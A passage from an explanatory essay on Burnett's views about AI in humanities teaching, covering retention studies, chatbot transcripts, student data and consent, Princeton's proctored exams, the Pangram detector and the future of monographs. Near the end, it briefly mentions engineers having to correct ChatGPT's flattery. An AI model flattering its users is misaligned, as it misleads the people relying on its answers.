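Andre Barcaui, a Brazilian social scientist, found the opposite over a longer period. He randomly assigned students to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, and gave them a surprise test after 45 days. *AI chatbot use can hinder students’ knowledge retention* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT group averaged 57.5 per cent and the other group 68.5 per cent.

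The difference in timing may explain part of the conflict, since a gain that lasts one week can disappear within six. The students may also have used the tools differently. Barcaui's group had unrestricted use of ChatGPT. In the Middlebury trial, the delayed improvement in essays was larger among students who asked AI to explain concepts than among students in general, which suggests that the benefit depends on what students ask AI to do. FutureEd describes a randomised experiment in Turkey in which high school students who used AI to study mathematics ultimately learned less than those who practised without it.

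None of these experiments tested anything like Burnett's assignment, in which students who had already done the reading questioned a chatbot about it. The Middlebury result still counts against Meyrat's claim that students who work with AI are "not thinking, and thus not learning". It is weaker evidence against Fritts, who fears what happens to people who rely on AI for years.

### Whose words are in the transcripts?

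Burnett's account of the papers depends on his students having really had the conversations they handed in. A Daily Nous commenter who signed as "A fool" warned that a chatbot could have written the submissions in full. For a couple of years, this commenter had wrongly believed that he or she had found a way to make students do their own work. Another commenter, Chen, thought most of the examples were real conversations, lightly edited, but was not sure how brilliant the students' own contributions were, since a chatbot can give an impressive answer to an ordinary question.

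Reports from elsewhere give teachers some reason to suspect that students are relying on AI. On Daily Nous, a commenter called Michel reported that 30 to 32 students in each section of 35 were doing so before the switch to supervised assessments. A student essayist in The Point wrote that most professors "have no clue" how students use it. Even a live conversation does not always prove that a student is working without AI. Daniel Weltman, a philosopher, described an online meeting with a student who kept defending a senseless claim in strange ways. Weltman realised only afterwards that the student had been typing his words into ChatGPT and reading the replies aloud.

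But Burnett's students had permission to use a chatbot, so they lacked the usual reason to hide it. In *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint*, Petrova (2026) describes research on college writing classes that allowed AI and gave guidance on using it. The students mostly used it for brainstorming and research, and seldom had it write whole essays. This fits Chen's guess better than the more pessimistic one.

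Burnett also heard Diego and Julia discuss the exercise in person with their classmates afterwards, and what they said is more trustworthy evidence of their thinking than any transcript. A teacher who wanted to be surer could ask for the full conversation along with the four pages, to see what each student typed and what they cut. With 200 students, though, nobody would have time to read it all, so Weinberg's objection still applies.

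### Student data and consent

Weltman keeps chatbots out of his assignments for a different reason. He wrote on Daily Nous that using most of them is immoral and that he does not want to require it of his students. He argues that students who use a chatbot help train it, and so contribute to a kind of development he considers "typically evil". He also objects to the energy the systems consume, how companies gathered their data, and the harm students may do to their own abilities.

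OpenAI's current terms partly support what he says about training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that the company may train its models on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out. The setting that allows this is on by default for free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Switching it off affects only new conversations. OpenAI does not train on "temporary" chats, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

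OpenAI does not train by default on data from ChatGPT Edu, its product for universities, or from ChatGPT for Teachers. A university that provides these accounts can therefore set Burnett's exercise without adding to the training data, unless it has chosen to share its data. A teacher without them can tell students to change the training setting or open a temporary chat before they begin. These are the 2026 terms, so they do not show what happened to conversations that Burnett's students had in 2025 or earlier.

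This assignment carries a greater privacy risk than most because a good conversation about attention can become personal. Jordan valued the chatbot because she felt free with it. Yet OpenAI warns users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", since authorised staff and contractors can read conversations for certain purposes, such as investigating abuse. Consent is also a problem, whatever settings students choose, because a student whose grade depends on the exercise cannot easily refuse it. A teacher who takes Weltman's objections seriously would have to offer another assignment of equal value.

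There has been little debate on this point. Weltman raised his objection in a comment about his own teaching and did not accuse Burnett of mishandling anyone's data. Burnett also printed his students' words in a national magazine, but no named critic appears to have asked what the students had agreed to.

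## What Burnett has said since

Burnett does not appear to have answered any critic by name. His closest thing to a general reply is "Style Wars", a Public Seminar article of 3 November 2026. He divides his readers into the hopeful and the horrified in a single sentence, then turns to the message that intrigued him most. A bot had emailed him to say that it found his New Yorker essay, *Will the Humanities Survive Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), interesting, had written a reply, and would like to know what he thought of it. He "took a pass". His refusal answered, for this one case, the question he had raised in the essay about the scholarly books that machines could now produce endlessly: "do we want to read them?"

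The new article is more practical than the essay. Burnett describes the last year or two on campus as "mounting chaos". AI systems are now so good at writing, mathematics and science that a teacher can hardly tell whether students are learning anything without standing next to them while they work. He calls such close supervision "super inefficient" and notes that universities have not taught that way for about a century. But Princeton has begun to supervise students this way in exams.

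### Supervised exams

Gene Jarrett, Princeton's dean of the faculty, and Michael Gordin, dean of the college, set out the university's reasons in *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (2026). Under the Honor Code of 1893, students sign a pledge that they have not cheated, and they must report anyone they suspect. The faculty took this to mean that no teacher should supervise an exam. A chatbot on a phone now makes cheating easier, and harder for nearby students to notice. Many students who do notice it make anonymous complaints, reportedly because they fear that classmates will shame them on social media, and the student-run Honor Committee finds these complaints hard to follow up. Teachers have meanwhile moved many take-home exams into the classroom, which has raised the tension.

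*After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that the faculty approved the change to supervised exams on 11 May 2026 with one vote against. It took effect on 1 July. Students were more divided, with 50.1 per cent of the 806 surveyed in favour of supervision and 44.9 per cent opposed. Under the Honor Code, students still sign the pledge and the Honor Committee still decides cases, now with the supervisor as a possible witness. In September, The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) described a rise in cases involving AI. The rise could reflect more cheating, more reporting or both.

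Supervised exams count against Burnett's 2025 claim, quoted by Daily Nous, that teachers can "no longer make students do the reading or the writing". They may even prompt some reading, since a student who expects a question on Kant has a reason to read him, although an AI summary may be enough to pass. But Princeton's new rule covers only exams taken in class. A different committee is responsible for papers, problem sets and take-home exams, and Jarrett and Gordin accept that supervision will not eliminate cheating even during in-class exams.

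The vote does not affect Burnett's other reason for giving up on compulsion, that it never educated anyone even when it worked. Murphy Sewall, a Princeton graduate who taught at public universities for 40 years, made a related point in a comment on Bonette's article. He blames cheating on the stress of competing with brilliant classmates and would rather redesign the assessments than watch the students, but he does not describe a redesigned assessment.

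### Pangram

Burnett is more excited about Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, because it could help teachers check papers written at home. He calls it a "gamechanger". Older plagiarism software looks for passages that match stored essays or published sources. A chatbot writes new sentences, so there is nothing to match. AI companies could add a watermark, a pattern in the choice of words or letters that software can find but readers would not notice. Burnett says they have mostly resisted because it would hurt their business.

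That leaves the style of the prose, which is Burnett's subject. Pangram is itself an AI system that has learned to recognise machine writing, and Burnett says nobody knows quite what it has learned. In its summary of the article, Public Seminar concedes that people may be unable to distinguish AI work from human work, then asks whether they need to, or whether they need "more appreciation for style". The n+1 editors wanted teachers and editors to catch chatbot prose by ear, while Burnett is impressed that Pangram seems to recognise it better than teachers and editors do.

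Independent testing supports much of his enthusiasm. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared how often four detectors mislabelled AI text as human (false negatives) and human text as AI (false positives), using a large collection of texts of different lengths and on different topics. Pangram's rates were both close to zero. It was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5 per cent or less and still catch AI text reliably. It was also fairly accurate on passages of under 50 words and on AI text that other software had altered to seem human.

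Even at the 0.5 per cent error limit, a university that ran 20,000 honest papers through a detector could accuse 100 innocent students. The test also dates from August 2025, so it did not include the chatbots students use now.

The writer Freddie deBoer found a different weakness after a reader accused him of using AI in an old post. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) recounts that Pangram rated a section of about 300 words as entirely AI-written, with high confidence. When he entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, Pangram rated all of it as human, again with high confidence. He could also split the section into pieces that Pangram rated as human. DeBoer says that he never uses AI to write or edit what he publishes. Readers have only his word for that, but the two verdicts cannot both be right, whoever wrote the section. This single case is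 weak evidence of how often Pangram is wrong. But it counts against Burnett's claim that the program can sometimes find a single machine-written sentence in a human paragraph, because the verdict on the section depended on how much of the surrounding text deBoer entered with it.

Pangram's results already have consequences outside universities. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that people credit it with exposing AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal and with helping to wreck a lucrative book deal. A teacher who relied on Pangram alone could do similar damage to a student. If it flags a paper, a sensible next step would be to ask the student to explain the paper in person.

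A detector also checks only the wording. A student can ask a chatbot for a thesis, an outline and the best quotations, then write every sentence without help, and even an accurate detector won't flag the essay. So Pangram may restore some of a teacher's power to make students write, but it does much less to make them read or think.

It also fits awkwardly with one of Burnett's complaints in 2025. He had asked a class of thirty undergraduates whether any had used AI, and nobody raised a hand. One student explained afterwards that nearly every syllabus included a threat to report AI users to the deans. Burnett called the students "paralyzed". A better detector gives such students more reason to keep quiet, unless their teachers also say clearly what they may do.

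### Schools outside the university

The interview in November magazine came out on 25 September 2025, but the conversation had begun the previous December, so some of it may be older than the essay. Burnett gives Moses another reason to doubt that teachers can make students read. He says teachers used to assume that students arrived able to concentrate on a long text, and that the industry that captures attention has ended that. Supervised exams can keep students off ChatGPT without giving them the patience to read a long book. Burnett also thinks long, immersive reading is vanishing just as people come to see how much it mattered.

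In *The 'Attention Economy' Is a Lie*, a New York Times essay of 10 January, Burnett, Loh and Schmidt (2026) cite a survey in which 75 per cent of respondents reported some kind of attention problem. They also cite the psychologist Gloria Mark, who has documented a steep fall over two decades in people's ability to stay on task at screens. These findings make the decline in long reading plausible but don't measure it, since neither is about reading books.

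Burnett also gives Moses examples from his own classes of work that students want to do. Before one graduate seminar, he and Jeff Dolven, his longtime co-teacher, gathered two dozen insects and spiders in the woods. They handed these out in vials, with instructions for observing and describing them. After half an hour they replaced the creatures with an Emily Dickinson poem, and the students followed the same instructions. In another seminar, each student chose a work, such as a poem or a piece of music, and every week wrote directions for experiencing it in a particular way, which the other students then tried to follow. One student told another to lie on a grave and listen to Chopin.

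These exercises partly answer Weinberg's doubt that there was anything new to teachers in the advice to give students work they want to do. The exercises are specific and don't require a chatbot, which would be little help with them anyway. But they come from Princeton graduate seminars, so they don't help the lecturer with 240 students.

Burnett's larger answer is to look beyond universities. He says that college now costs so much, and the job market is so brutal, that students have to think about the return on their money, which makes it hard for a university to claim that its main purpose is to form free people. He sees a need for "thousands of new schools", some accredited and many not, for young and old, on subjects that might include attention, the environment or AI. In the New Yorker essay he had looked for a revival in the ruins of the old curriculum, but he now expects much of it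 to happen elsewhere.

Such schools could reach people who will never attend Princeton, and since they would not give grades, they would not have to force anyone to study. They would do less to address the fear Julian expressed on Daily Nous that the humanities will become a pastime for the elite. A student who has a job and needs a degree cannot easily spend evenings at a school that does not grant one. Burnett says only that people will fund the schools in many different ways.

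Burnett's latest book makes it harder to describe him as simply resigned, as the n+1 editors did. He is one of the editors of the Friends of Attention's *Attensity! A Manifesto of the Attention Liberation Movement*, published on 20 January 2026. In its opening lines, the Friends of Attention call for a movement against human fracking and insist that "deceit and exploitation are never inevitable." That is close to the n+1 editors' own view, though they would still disagree with him about chatbots in class.

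Burnett's other recent interviews add little to the dispute. His website lists several from 2026 under *On attention*, including ones in La Repubblica, Respekt and El Confidencial, and describes them as being about attention and human fracking.

### The future of the monograph

Burnett's prediction that it will make little sense to write traditional history monographs within five years cannot be checked until April 2030. In the first reply on Hacker News, a technology forum, a commenter wrote that "effectively nobody reads these books" already and called them "proof of work" for tenure files. The phrase comes from computing, where it means a demanding calculation that shows someone has made an effort. If that is what monographs are for, Burnett's case gets stronger, because a book that a machine can easily generate no longer proves that its author did any work. Universities would then have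 to judge historians in some other way, and monographs would lose their purpose even if as many people read them as before.

Another commenter objected to the idea that a book with very few readers is worthless. This person works in a branch of applied mathematics that has, by their own estimate, at most 250 living contributors, who write monographs more or less for one another, yet existing technology depends on the field. Historians can make a similar argument, since a specialist study read by fifty people may shape the textbooks and lectures that reach thousands. But specialists who read for the findings might be content to get them from a machine. After his session with two chatbots in September 2026, Oliver expected AI to undercut historical scholarship "quite severely".

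Other commenters argued over whether readers would care who wrote a book. One pointed out that people still watch the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, although computers play far better, because they want to see what a person can do. Another imagined loving two novels and then learning that a machine had written one of them, and asked why that should make the novel worse. The chess comparison suits a historian whom people read for a distinctive voice or judgment better than one who writes a sound study of grain prices, which people read mostly for the information.

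The suggestion to test readers with blind samples now has a partial answer for fiction. dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) covers research published by Cambridge University Press. A history monograph would be a harder test, because an expert reader can check the footnotes and judge the sources as well as the prose. Nobody appears to have run that test on whole monographs. Unscanned archives also limit what a machine can do at the push of a button. Many monographs rely on archival papers that a model cannot use until someone has found and digitized them.

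Breen gives reasons to expect that historians' skills will become more valuable even if their books become less so. He contrasts the engineers who had to correct ChatGPT's flattery with people who repaired a steam engine in the 1850s or an IBM mainframe in the 1950s, who probably never had to think about rhetoric or cultural difference. The contrast shows that the skills are useful, but not that AI companies will hire historians or that universities will keep paying for them.

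Breen also thinks AI makes those skills harder to teach, because it makes effort optional. Students who have never had writer's block, he writes, have never felt the pleasure of breaking through it. He once taught a course in Columbia's core curriculum that covered more than a dozen weighty books, with a week each for the Bible and the Quran. Little of it was fun or easy, and "probably for that very reason" he learned more from teaching it than from any other course. His experience is some evidence against relying on work that students already find attractive. Breen's plan for his Darwin game combines the two approaches. Students would read Darwin first, play the game using what they had learned, discuss the reading in person and write an essay in class.
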